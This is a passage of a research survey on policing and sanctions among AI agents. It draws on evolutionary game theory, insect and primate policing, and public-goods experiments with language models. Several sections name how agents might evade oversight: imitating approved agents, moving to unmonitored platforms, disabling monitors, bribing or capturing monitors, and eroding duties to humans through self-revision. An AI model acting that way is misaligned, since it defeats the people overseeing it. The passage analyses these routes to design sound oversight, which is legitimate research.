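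Forty farms were replaced every round. Each farm's only memory was its constitution, which was limited to ten principles of at most 50 words after revision and also had to hold what the farm had learned about seeds. After each round, every farm revised its constitution based on its recent results. Each farm also had a 25 percent chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten principle slots from scratch.

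| Starting constitution | Average share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Simple enforcement gave humans 44 percent more beer than altruism did, although refused trades reduced total production by 7 percent. Under the recursive rule, farms shared a larger part of their output, but total production fell by another 2,750 units, so humans received only 60 more. Pragmatic farms refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but sent humans a quarter more beer.

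Sharing declined in every treatment. In the last 20 rounds, farms in the first three treatments sent humans about 6 percent of their beer on average, compared with the 50 percent their constitutions originally required. Pragmatic farms shared more than the others throughout, but their sharing declined too. In most constitutions, the sharing rules became weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes about growth and seed yields, but the constitutions didn't become openly selfish. Farms kept refusing many trades even when there was little sharing left to protect.

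The differences between the enforcement treatments are less certain than the table suggests. Chassang reports a p-value of 5.9 percent for the difference in sharing between norm enforcers and altruistic enforcers, and of 85.6 percent for the difference in beer sent to humans. The p-values for the pragmatic farms' advantage in beer over either of these groups are about 5 percent. The averages and standard errors in the paper imply a clearer advantage, of 2.8 and 3.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. Both calculations rest on only ten runs per treatment.

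Other models gave similar results. In ten runs per treatment with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model, the shares were 16.9, 25.2, 27.1 and 34.4 percent, in the same order as in the table. Pragmatic farms also came first in two single-run comparisons with gpt-5-mini, at about 40 percent, but norm enforcers trailed altruistic enforcers in one. The evidence therefore looks fairly solid that some enforcement helps and that the pragmatic version does best, but not that the recursive rule helps.

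It is harder to say why the pragmatic farms did best. The four constitutions contain two, three, four and five principles, and the longer ones mention sharing more often. A constitution that repeats a duty may take longer to lose it. A treatment that repeated the duty to share five times without any enforcement would help separate the effect of repetition from that of enforcement. The pragmatic farms also depart from the theory. They share 30 percent even with a selfish partner, whereas Proposition 4 relies on sharing nothing when enforcers are few.

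### What the results depend on

The simulation's mutation rate is much higher than Propositions 3 and 4 assume. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) cites $1/(N\ln N)$ as the rate below which the rare-mutation method is valid, which is about 0.2 percent for 100 farms. In the simulation, each farm's duty to share has a 2.5 percent chance per round of being randomly rewritten, and the revision of the whole constitution adds to that. Chassang chose high rates to speed up evolution and save money.

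Frequent rewriting may explain the collapse better than Proposition 3 does. In a very large population where 40 percent of farms are replaced each round and norm enforcers share half their output, the model's equations imply that enforcers can keep their majority only if revisions turn fewer than about 4.3 percent of them selfish each round, assuming that none turn back. Above that rate, selfish farms accumulate faster than exclusion removes them and eventually pass the one-third barrier without help from chance. If frequent rewriting is the cause, the most useful protection would be to stop agents from rewriting the principles that concern people, whatever enforcement they use.

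The enforcers' tolerance probably also speeds up the decline. Enforcers share 50 percent but accept partners who promise 40. A farm that lowers its own share to 40 percent keeps all its partners and invests 60 percent of its beer instead of 50, so it expands 20 percent faster.

Exclusion also works only if production is decentralised, as Chassang acknowledges. If a selfish farm could grow both crops and make more than half the beer alone that it would make by trading, it would invade norm enforcers who share half their output, even if they all refused to trade with it. A company whose agents do everything in-house would cause the same problem. A few companies supplying most of the underlying language models would not necessarily cause it, because the agents built on those models could still depend on one another.

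The strongest assumption is that farms can read each other's constitutions and that the constitutions govern what farms do. Exclusion can work even if enforcers sometimes fail to recognise openly selfish farms. If a rare selfish farm passes as a norm enforcer with probability $d$, it invests $d$ on average while the enforcers invest $1-s$, so with $s=0.5$ the norm holds as long as enforcers recognise the selfish farm more than half the time. But if farms that share slightly too little are much harder to recognise, the norm can still erode in small steps, as in Ely and Szentes's economy.

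Chassang notes that although Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, outsiders can't easily check whether a model applies it in every important decision. Agents could instead judge partners by their past conduct, which would require honest reports from other agents. Chassang suggests training agents to recognise bad conduct, keep evidence of it and report it to humans and other agents. Ali and Miller's example shows why a victim might not report an offender who can never return. Checking an agent's decisions thoroughly could also require access to its developer's internal records and trade secrets, which the developer is unlikely to give to its rivals' agents. An independent inspector might get that access, but somebody would have to pay for the inspections before anyone had misbehaved.

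## Dedicated police and enforcement paid for in advance

Pooled enforcement is one way to fund punishment. Agents pay into a pool before they interact, and the pool pays for punishing rule-breakers, much as taxes pay for a town's police.

### How a punishment fund works

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared such a fund with peer punishment in a public goods game for groups of up to five. With the values from their main simulations, a round has four steps:

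1. Each player decides whether to take part or to stay out and earn a safe income of 1.
2. Players who take part can pay a fee of 0.7 into a punishment fund.
3. They can also contribute 1 to a joint project, which triples each contribution and divides it among the other participants.
4. The fund fines every participant who contributed nothing to the project, by 0.7 for each group member who paid the fee. Under a stricter rule, it also fines participants who contributed to the project but not to the fund.

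If all five players pay for both the project and the fund, each earns $3-1-0.7=1.3$. A defector among four payers collects 3 but is fined $4\times0.7=2.8$, leaving 0.2, so the fund deters defection. A player who contributes to the project but skips the fee is a second-order free rider. This player earns 2 under the lenient rule, so free riders displace the payers. Defectors can then move in because nobody finances the fund. Under the stricter rule, the free rider is also fined 2.8 and ends up with −0.8.

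The fund's managers can spot free riders even if nobody has offended for years, because they only have to check who has paid, whereas moralistic peer punishers have to wait until somebody offends.

For a population of 100 in which mutations are very rare and players always copy whoever earns more, Sigmund and colleagues' formulas give these long-run results:

| Enforcers in the population | Are second-order free riders punished? | Share of time each type of enforcer dominates |
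|---|---|---|
| fund payers | no | 14% |
| fund payers | yes | 100% |
| peer punishers | yes or no | 94% |
| both | no | peer punishers 95%, fund payers 0.3% |
| both | yes | fund payers 100% |

Under the stricter rule, the fund fines peer punishers too because they don't pay its fee, so fund payers displace them. In economic experiments, people have also moved from peer punishment to a fund when second-order free riders could be punished.

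The fund also withstands frequent mutation better, which matters for agents that developers keep retraining. In the simulations where free riders went unpunished, peer punishers prevailed, but cooperation collapsed once players switched strategy at random about 1 percent of the time. A fund that fined non-payers collapsed only at a much higher rate of random switching.

Both kinds of enforcement emerged only when players could stay out of the game. In a compulsory game, a lone payer among defectors pays for both the fund and the project alone, and a fine of 0.7 is too small to change anyone's behavior. Agents that have to share a database are therefore unlikely to start a fund by themselves. But if people set one up for them, the payoffs above suggest that it could last while mutations are rare, since payers earn 1.3 and a lone defector earns 0.2.

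### The fee when nobody offends

In a peaceful population, peer punishers have no one to punish and earn 2 each. Fund payers earn 1.3, or 35 percent less, because they must still pay the fee. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

In the hawk-dove game, suppose every dove pays a fee $G$ per encounter and the fund keeps hawks out. Doves then average $V/2-G$. When $V<C$, the unpoliced population averages $V/2-V^2/2C$, so the agents gain from the fund only if

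$$G<\frac{V^2}{2C}.$$

With $V=4$ and $C=10$, agents gain from a fund only if the fee is below 0.8. For software agents that recover quickly from a lost fight, with $C=0.1$, the unpoliced population consists entirely of hawks and averages a payoff of 1.95, so the fee must be below 0.05. These agents would hardly pay for their own police, even if their fights did great damage to bystanders, because the calculation leaves out bystanders' losses. The bystanders would have a reason to pay in order to prevent that damage.

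The fee also makes offending slightly more attractive, since a hawk can skip it. A hawk among paying doves earns $V-pF$, while each dove earns $V/2-G$. The expected penalty $pF$ needed to deter hawks therefore rises from $V/2$ to $V/2+G$, unless the fund separately punishes non-payment.

After a long peace, everyone may be tempted to lower the fee. A news article on models of punishment (Nature, 2010) raised the possibility that prolonged cooperation might weaken belief in the need for policing and let defectors take over. Fines on non-payers stop individuals from leaving the fund, but they don't stop all the payers from agreeing to lower the fee. A small force can suppress rare hawks and still be too small to reverse a mass release, as the example with limited inspection capacity showed.

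### When policing spreads without fines

Agents keep paying into the fund because they would otherwise be fined. Agents may also invest in policing voluntarily if their own success depends on their group's success. Frank modelled this case in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995) and explained the result more fully in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (1996).

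Groups compete with one another while their members compete over a shared resource. Let $z_{ij}$ be the competitiveness of member $j$ of group $i$, and $\bar z_i$ the group's average. Without policing, the member's fitness is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{z_{ij}}{\bar z_i}\,(1-\bar z_i).$$

The first factor is the member's share of the resource. The second is the group's productivity, which falls as members compete harder.

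Under selection, competitiveness settles at $z^*=1-r$, where relatedness $r$ is how much the group's average trait rises when one member's trait rises by one unit. A group of identical copies has $r=1$. In a group of $N$ members who are no more alike than chance, $r=1/N$, because each member is one $N$th of the group. Ten unrelated agents therefore reach a competitiveness of 0.9 and a fitness of 0.1, a tenth of what they could have had.

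Now let each member invest $a_{ij}$ in policing, at a cost of $c$ per unit, and let $\bar a_i$ be the group's average investment. Fitness becomes

$$w_{ij}=\left[\bar a_i-c\,a_{ij}+(1-\bar a_i)\frac{z_{ij}}{\bar z_i}\right]\left[1-(1-\bar a_i)\,\bar z_i\right].$$

Policing divides a share $\bar a_i$ of the resource equally, whatever the members' competitiveness, and prevents the same share of the damage. In a population without policing, everyone has fitness $r$. A rare mutant that invests $a$ raises its group's average to $ra$, so its fitness is

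$$(1-ca)\,[1-(1-ra)(1-r)].$$

For small $a$, this exceeds $r$ when

$$r<1-c.$$

Policing spreads most easily when relatedness, $r$, is low. With $c=0.25$ and $r=0.1$, a mutant that invests fully in policing has a fitness of $0.75\times0.19=0.14$, compared with 0.10 for everyone else. With $r=0.9$, the mutant's fitness is $0.75\times0.99=0.74$, compared with 0.90, and it dies out. Distantly related agents waste so much that a mutant gains more from policing than the quarter of its fitness it gives up. Close relatives already hold back, so policing gains them too little to make up for that loss.

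*Altruism in insect societies and beyond* defines relatedness to include similar behaviour without shared genes, so the model can in principle describe AI agents. It suggests that a marketplace of agents from ten companies needs police more than a fleet of copies does. Even among copies, though, the model predicts restraint only after selection has favoured groups that waste less, and few developers select their agents that way.

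Once policing starts to spread, selection raises it towards $a=1$. Competitiveness also rises, towards $(1-r)/[r(1-c)]$. In the example with $r=0.1$ and $c=0.25$, it goes from 0.9 to 12, because members put more effort into getting past the police. Frank compares these members to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes them explode at the surface. If the police disappeared, the group would be far worse off than one that never had them.

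The figure of 12 is extreme because this version of the model has no fitness penalty for being competitive. When Frank added one, competitiveness stayed lower and tended to fall once policing became thorough. Even so, a lack of conflict in a policed population is poor evidence that its members are restrained.

Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, gives an example that works more like a lottery than a police force. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each chromosome of a pair normally has an equal chance of getting in, though some get in more than half the time, which biologists call meiotic drive. With equal chances, neither chromosome can gain at the other's expense, so each does better only if the whole animal does. A platform that allocates disputed computing time by lottery would give hawks and doves the same average payoff, $V/2$. This works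 only if the platform controls the resource and agents can't seize it by other means.

### Who does the policing

Small differences in resources can turn mutual policing into a specialised job. In Frank's example with $c=0.1$, half of each group has 7.5 percent more resources than average and the other half has 7.5 percent less. That difference is enough for the stronger half to invest twice the average amount in policing and the weaker half nothing. The stronger members spend their whole surplus on policing, so everyone ends up with the same fitness. If AI agents followed this pattern, the best-resourced ones would become the police, which would be a problem if they themselves had to be restrained.

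When an agent's task is policing, the task reward can outweigh the impact penalty that would otherwise discourage it from punishing. But the designer has then made an agent that readily interferes with others, so the definition of an offender matters even more.

### Corrections to Frank's model

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, found several assumptions that make policing look easier to evolve than it probably is. First, Frank's equation multiplies the cost of policing, $c$, by the group's productivity, so the cost almost vanishes when competition has made the group unproductive. When El Mouden and colleagues removed this factor, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

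A simplified calculation shows why. If the mutant loses a fixed $ca$ instead of a share of its depleted income, its advantage for small $a$ is $a\,[r(1-r)-c]$, and policing spreads only when

$$r(1-r)>c.$$

With $c=0.1$, relatedness must be between about 0.11 and 0.89. Ten unrelated agents, with $r=0.1$, fall just outside this range, although the original model allows them a cost of almost 0.9. A software agent's cost seems closer to fixed, since reading another agent's logs takes the same computing time whether or not the group is doing well.

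Frank also assumed that policing can recover everything the group loses to selfishness. El Mouden and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that full policing doesn't evolve. The same would presumably hold for AI agents that delete files nobody can restore. Large groups and competition among relatives also hindered policing. But policing persisted more easily once established than it spread from nothing, which is an argument for people to install it at the start.

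### Worker police in insect colonies

Honeybee workers can lay eggs but rarely do. Their unfertilised eggs develop into males, and other workers usually destroy the eggs. The explanation, which Francis Ratnieks formalised in 1988, is that once a queen has mated with more than two males, a worker is on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males.

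Ratnieks and Wenseleers also estimate how many workers would lay eggs if nobody policed them. In a large colony whose workers have relatedness $r$, the share is

$$\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

For honeybees, with $r=0.3$, this gives 54 percent. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, using dissections to count workers with active ovaries. They measured policing by how much less often worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid ones. Five of the ten species show the range:

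| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Relatedness of workers | Egg-laying workers, with queen | Egg-laying workers, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.30 | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| German wasp | 100% | 0.46 | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| European hornet | 98.0% | 0.68 | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 94.1% | 0.71 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Asian paper wasp | 41.4% | 0.75 | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (correlation −0.94). Workers don't police in colonies that have lost their queen, so the last column helps to separate enforced restraint from voluntary restraint. More than a third of honeybee workers lay eggs in these colonies, so their restraint is largely enforced. About as many Norwegian wasp workers lay eggs without a queen as with one, which suggests that their restraint is largely voluntary.

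The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the police, because a colony without a queen is also dying and raises a last batch of males, which gives workers another reason to lay. With only ten species, an unmeasured difference between them could also contribute to the correlation. Still, honeybee workers have evidently kept the ability to lay through many generations of policing, as deterred hawks would keep the disposition to fight.

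Workers also evade policing. Some Cape honeybees lay eggs that escape detection, possibly by imitating the chemistry of queen-laid eggs. Dwarf honeybee workers lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and so stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen who polices them. An AI agent might similarly imitate an approved agent, move to a platform without monitors, or disable its monitor.

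Controlling the resources offenders need can work better than catching offenders afterward. Adult honeybees decide how much each larva eats, and only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen. *Melipona* larvae develop in closed cells of equal size, so workers can't limit their food. Up to 20 percent become queens, and workers kill the surplus queens. For AI agents, limiting how many copies can run resembles the honeybee method, while deleting aggressive agents after release resembles the *Melipona* method.

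### Monkeys and soybeans

Policing in a monkey group can do more than stop fights. Among pigtailed macaques, the most powerful monkeys sometimes step between two fighters and end the conflict without taking sides, occasionally without even a threat, according to Scientific American's *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability*. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) temporarily removed three of these powerful males from a captive group of 84 and compared the group's behaviour with and without them.

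Without these males, aggression increased and the remaining monkeys had fewer partners and fewer indirect connections. They also formed tighter cliques and associated more with monkeys like themselves. If the same held for AI agents, good policing would let them work with unfamiliar partners, whereas exclusion makes them more selective.

The study covered only one captive group. Powerful males may also do more than police, so Flack and colleagues analysed their other possible functions and the removal of a low-ranking female. Flack (2005) examined why some monkeys lose little by policing, and how widely the group agrees that an individual can use force successfully. If all agents expect an AI monitor to win conflicts with them, it might likewise need to suspend very few of them.

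Soybeans enforce cooperation between species. They house bacteria in root swellings called nodules and feed them in return for nitrogen. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested what happens when the bacteria stop supplying nitrogen, using a split-root experiment, which lets researchers treat parts of one plant's roots differently. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that the plants cut resources to nodules whose bacteria fixed no nitrogen.

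This sanction falls on a whole nodule of bacteria, so it can reduce the reproduction of an unhelpful lineage instead of removing one bacterium at a time. The plant also stops spending resources on a partner that gives nothing back. A customer who cancels a careless agent is in a similar position, but only if the customer suffers the damage. Frank argues more generally that selection may not favour hosts suppressing competition among their residents if doing so brings the hosts no direct benefit.

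### Police that break the rules

Most models of institutional punishment don't cover whether the institution stays honest. Nguyen and colleagues state the usual assumption that the institution takes no part in the game and isn't subject to selection, so nothing can outcompete it. This assumption fits a court reasonably well but an AI police force badly, because developers would copy, retrain and replace police agents as they do other agents.

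In the tree wasp, police workers punish others for laying eggs but lay eggs themselves. *Thriving on selfishness* (Bownds, 2010) describes an analysis by Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson in which punishers earn the right to cheat by punishing other cheats. Peter Richerson, who studies the evolution of cooperation, said that this right in effect compensates the punishers, although it is simpler than a salary. A *Nature* article also describes a less calculating type, the "sincere" punisher, who condemns some kinds of cheating while practising others.

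Doves can be better off with such police than with none. Suppose that police make up a share $e$ of the population, keep out all hawks, take $V$ from every dove they meet and share with each other. Doves then earn $(1-e)V/2$, the same as if the police were ordinary hawks. Without police, hawks would settle at a share $V/C$ of the population, so doves gain from police as long as $e<V/C$. With $V=4$, $C=10$ and 5 percent police, a dove earns 1.9 instead of 1.2. Outsiders gain too, since hawkish acts fall from 0.8 to about 0.1 per encounter.

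The police, however, earn 3.9, twice as much as the doves. If operators copy whichever agents earn the most, police agents multiply, and once they exceed 40 percent of the population, doves would be better off with hawks. Somebody has to fix the number of police agents regardless of what they earn. Keeping them out of the contests they supervise would be safer still.

Bribery limits how well large fines deter hawks. Suppose a monitor catches a fifth of hawkish acts and the official penalty is 20. The expected penalty is 4, twice what is needed when $V=4$. But if the monitor's operator earns 1 for each report, it will accept any bribe above 1 not to report. A hawk that pays just over 1 when caught loses only about 0.2 per encounter, and hawks settle at 36 percent. Doubling the official penalty would not reduce that share, because the size of the bribe depends on what the operator loses by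 not reporting.

Auditing the monitor raises the price of a bribe. If auditors discover one bribe in ten and the monitor's operator then loses 100, the operator won't accept less than $1+0.1\times100=11$. Hawks then lose $0.2\times11=2.2$ per encounter, which is enough to keep them out even if the monitor would still take a bribe. The auditors could be corrupt too, but a few honest ones may suffice because they only have to examine the monitor's decisions.

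An enforcer can be captured without a bribe if its own interests already favour one side. In bees, for example, worker policing moves reproduction from workers to the queen, and Frank notes that this kind of policing doesn't by itself make a colony more productive. If a company's police agents ran on a shared marketplace and the company copied them when its sales rose, selection would favour police that were strict with rivals' agents and lenient with the company's own, even if no employee intended it.

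### Who can remove the police

Fining agents that don't pay into a punishment fund keeps the fund stable, but it also protects corrupt managers, because an agent that stops paying in protest receives the same fine as a free rider. Sigmund and colleagues leave open who would oversee the managers, but their payoffs show how much corrupt managers could take.

Each player earns $2-G$ when everyone pays the fee $G$, and 1 by staying out. The managers can therefore raise the fee from 0.7 to almost 1 and keep the difference without driving players out. In a compulsory game, a player's best alternative to paying is to defect and keep 0.2 after the fines, so the fee can rise to almost 1.8. If the managers can also raise the fines, they can charge more than cooperation is worth. The freedom to leave therefore limits abuse, and it also helps a fund to start. Agents that depend on a single platform have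 little freedom to leave, and their operators may not have much more.

People can keep the power to remove corrupt monitors, which the policed agents lack. Chassang's proposal to hold some capable models in reserve as monitors would help, since monitors that rarely meet other agents have few chances to make deals with them. Someone who doesn't profit from the contests would have to keep control of the reserve. That person would also need the authority to withdraw a corrupt monitor's weights and credentials, because a scheduler could otherwise restart a deleted copy within a minute.

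## Experiments with language-model and learning agents

The models described so far assume that agents respond to sanctions in particular ways. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by letting language models fine, punish or reward one another in simple games. Their reports tend to merge three questions: whether agents punish, whether punishment changes how others behave during the same run, and whether restrained agents survive when researchers copy the most successful ones. The answers can differ, because agents may punish a lot without improving anyone's behavior, and agents that behave well under threat may still earn less than their rivals and disappear.

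### Whether agents punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had sets of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60 percent before the members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions could also spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. Without punishment, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

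| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
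| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |

The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering, and all of them contributed less than the four conventional models. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the conventional models rarely punished. They gave more than 15 rewards for every punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. High contributions from language models therefore didn't depend on frequent punishment, although the possibility of being punished may have helped.

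The ratios don't measure how much agents punished in total, but the payoffs give some indication. Agents running o3-mini at high effort contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which should have earned each of them about 47.5 a round. They earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Punishment therefore probably explains most of the shortfall.

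Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) asked whether agents would write punishment into their own rules in *Internal vs. External*. Six agents running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game for 40 rounds and could again pay one token to take three from another player. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the poorest player. In some runs, the agents also proposed and voted on rules every ten rounds. Other groups did the same in a grid world, where agents could attack and steal, and in a trading game.

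In 30 runs with voting, ten per game, no agent proposed that agents give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. In 29 of the runs, the agents instead adopted administrative penalties, such as a 5 percent deduction for contributing too little. The simulation did not enforce these penalties. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate sanctions against its own members. The set-up could also explain the result. The trading game had no action for harming another agent, and the prompt asking for proposals didn't mention punishment, although the instructions for playing the public goods game did.

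The agents seem to have punished without any rule telling them to. The appendix lists no spending on punishment in any run of the public goods game, but its other figures suggest there was some. In one version of the game the pot didn't grow, so contributing only moved tokens around and a group could lose wealth only through punishment. Groups without written rules ended with about 13 percent less than they had received, which implies that they spent about 58 tokens on punishment per run. Their overall scores, which subtract a small amount for punishment, are lower by the amount that 58 tokens would produce. By the same calculation, groups that voted on rules spent about 11 tokens. Niranjani and colleagues don't report these estimates, which are reconstructed from the published averages.

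It also matters whom agents punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeated the ten-round game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had used to study antisocial punishment in 16 cities. The players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in groups of four. At three sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Each extra token contributed brought another 0.62 units of punishment at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 at 7 billion and 0.41 at 14 billion. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more, with each extra token contributed reducing punishment by 0.25 units.

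Revenge doesn't explain why the models punished high contributors, though it may explain why people do. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, high contributors drew more punishment even in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. At 7 billion, the first-round pattern was reversed, and Teo treats all the results on targeting as provisional. If they hold up, such agents would make poor enforcers, because penalising doves more often than hawks helps the hawks.

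### Whether punishment changes conduct

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game can't show how sanctions affect contributions, because the agents chose whether to join the group with sanctions. Teo compared the same models with and without punishment. At every size, agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less in the final round when punishment was available. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens.

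The two results are only partly comparable because people and the Qwen models behaved differently without punishment. People's contributions had fallen to about 3 tokens by the end, so punishment could raise them a lot, while the Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The model with 7 billion parameters contributed 15.6 of its 20 tokens in the last round, so punishment could have added at most 4.4. This limit explains why punishment did not greatly increase the models' contributions, but not why their contributions fell with punishment.

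Contributions fell most in the 3-billion-parameter model, where punishment was almost unrelated to contributions, and fell a little even in the largest model, which punished the right agents. Bad targeting therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the fall, although an agent punished for contributing does have a reason to contribute less. Teo's broader finding suggests that the models may also learn little from punishment because they hardly revise their behaviour during a game. Level-k theory ranks players by how many steps they reason ahead about what others will do, and Teo argues that these models pick a level suited to the type of game and keep to it. Even when the prompt said that a round was the last, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount.

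Niranjani and colleagues' strongest result seems to favour punishment. Besides letting agents vote, they ran a search program that used a language model to write rules, tested the rules in simulated games and kept those with the best results. For the public goods game, the search produced three rules: agents should contribute all ten tokens each round, spend one token on punishing a player who contributed less, and announce that they will contribute in full. Groups with these rules scored 0.472 on a measure that combines wealth and survival and subtracts conflict, compared with 0.376 for groups that voted and 0.336 for groups without rules.

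Agents under the evolved rules contributed almost everything, so they had almost nobody to punish. The threat of punishment may have made them contribute, or they may simply have followed the instruction to contribute. Testing the rules with the punishment rule removed would help separate these explanations. The search program's instructions also included a description of the punishment action and an explanation of why free riding benefits an individual agent, so its discovery of punishment is less surprising than it sounds.

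The evolved rules did badly when the pot shrank by a quarter instead of growing by half. The agents kept contributing even though every ten tokens returned only 7.5 to the group, and they now scored 0.477, lower than groups without rules (0.513) and groups that voted (0.536). As Boyd and Richerson warned about punishment among people, a rule can persist after it has begun to harm everyone who follows it.

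Unlike these language models, agents that learn by reinforcement adjust their later behavior after each penalty. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained such agents to forage in a simulated world where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry more successfully when other agents punished those that ate it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved results further because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules. Penalties imposed from outside the group can also change how learning agents behave, as in the pricing experiment described earlier.

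### Punishment by peers and by the platform

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared peer sanctions with platform fines in the same market. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. A trader could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. The prompt told agents that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own payoff. Simple programs that always cheated joined the market in three waves: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150.

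With peer sanctions, an agent could anonymously give up one unit of its own payoff to take three from any other agent. The platform instead followed fixed rules, penalizing any agent that cheated in more than 40 percent of its trades over five rounds, cheated the same partner three times in that period, or produced or traded too little. Penalties started with a warning, then rose through fines of 2, 4 and 6 to a three-round suspension. An agent that behaved well for two rounds moved back down the scale.

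Ng and Shen adapted this ladder from *Institutional AI* (2026), in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues proposed a way to control collusion between language-model agents in a market. Their "governance graph" is a public set of rules. One program watches the market for signs of misconduct, and another moves offenders through increasingly severe penalties. Because the rules are public and mechanical, no agent has to decide whether to punish or give up any of its own payoff to do so.

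The payoffs below are the sums of honest agents' average payoffs per round:

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 (no added cheats) | Rounds 151–200 (16 added cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links to cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Platform fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 189 | 852 |
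| Peer sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Platform penalties made no difference until cheating agents were added, after which the penalties helped. These agents couldn't respond to fines because they were programmed to cheat every time, so most of the benefit probably came from suspensions, which kept them out of the market.

Second-order free riding, which Ng and Shen blame for the failure of peer sanctions, can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished, the market with peer sanctions should have done about as well as the one with messages only, but it did 41 percent worse in the first 50 rounds, before any added cheats arrived. Agents may have punished honest partners, or traded less because they feared punishment. Counting the sanctions against honest traders would show which.

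The two most successful arrangements worked without punishment. One used a mediator that carries out both sides of a trade, which leaves no opportunity to cheat, and the other cut links, which is a form of exclusion. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between peer sanctions and the rest is large enough to take more seriously, at least for this model and prompt.

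The cheats were also easy for the platform to police. An agent could stay within the limits on cheating if it cheated in two trades out of five and never three times with the same partner. Ng and Shen tested cleverer attackers only against the mediator. These attackers ran on a language model, with prompts written to do as much damage as possible, and the most damaging attack lowered honest agents' payoffs by 13.3 percent.

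### Model size, wording and unreadable replies

Some disagreements between these studies probably come from differences in the models they used. Most of the models in Teo's study are small, and only the largest punished low contributors more. But size doesn't reliably predict whom a model punishes, since the three models that punished high contributors were neither the smallest nor the largest.

The comparison between reasoning and conventional models has a similar problem, because the models differ in more than reasoning. The three settings of o3-mini offer a cleaner test, since they change mainly how much the model reasons. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, which is the opposite of what "corrupted by reasoning" would suggest. But more reasoning went with both more generosity and more free riding. Between low and high effort, the share of contributions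 of at least 15 tokens rose from 0 to 66 percent, and the share of contributions of 5 or fewer rose from 7 to 30 percent.

Prompts can affect agents' behavior as much as the choice of model. Ng and Shen told their agents to be selfish, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such an instruction, including in a version of its game where contributing could only lose a player money. With a neutrally worded prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed 18 of its 40 units on average, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 19.9. When the prompt added that only the player's own payoff mattered, these averages fell to 0.3 and 1.4, but Grok 4.20's barely changed, remaining at 36.7.

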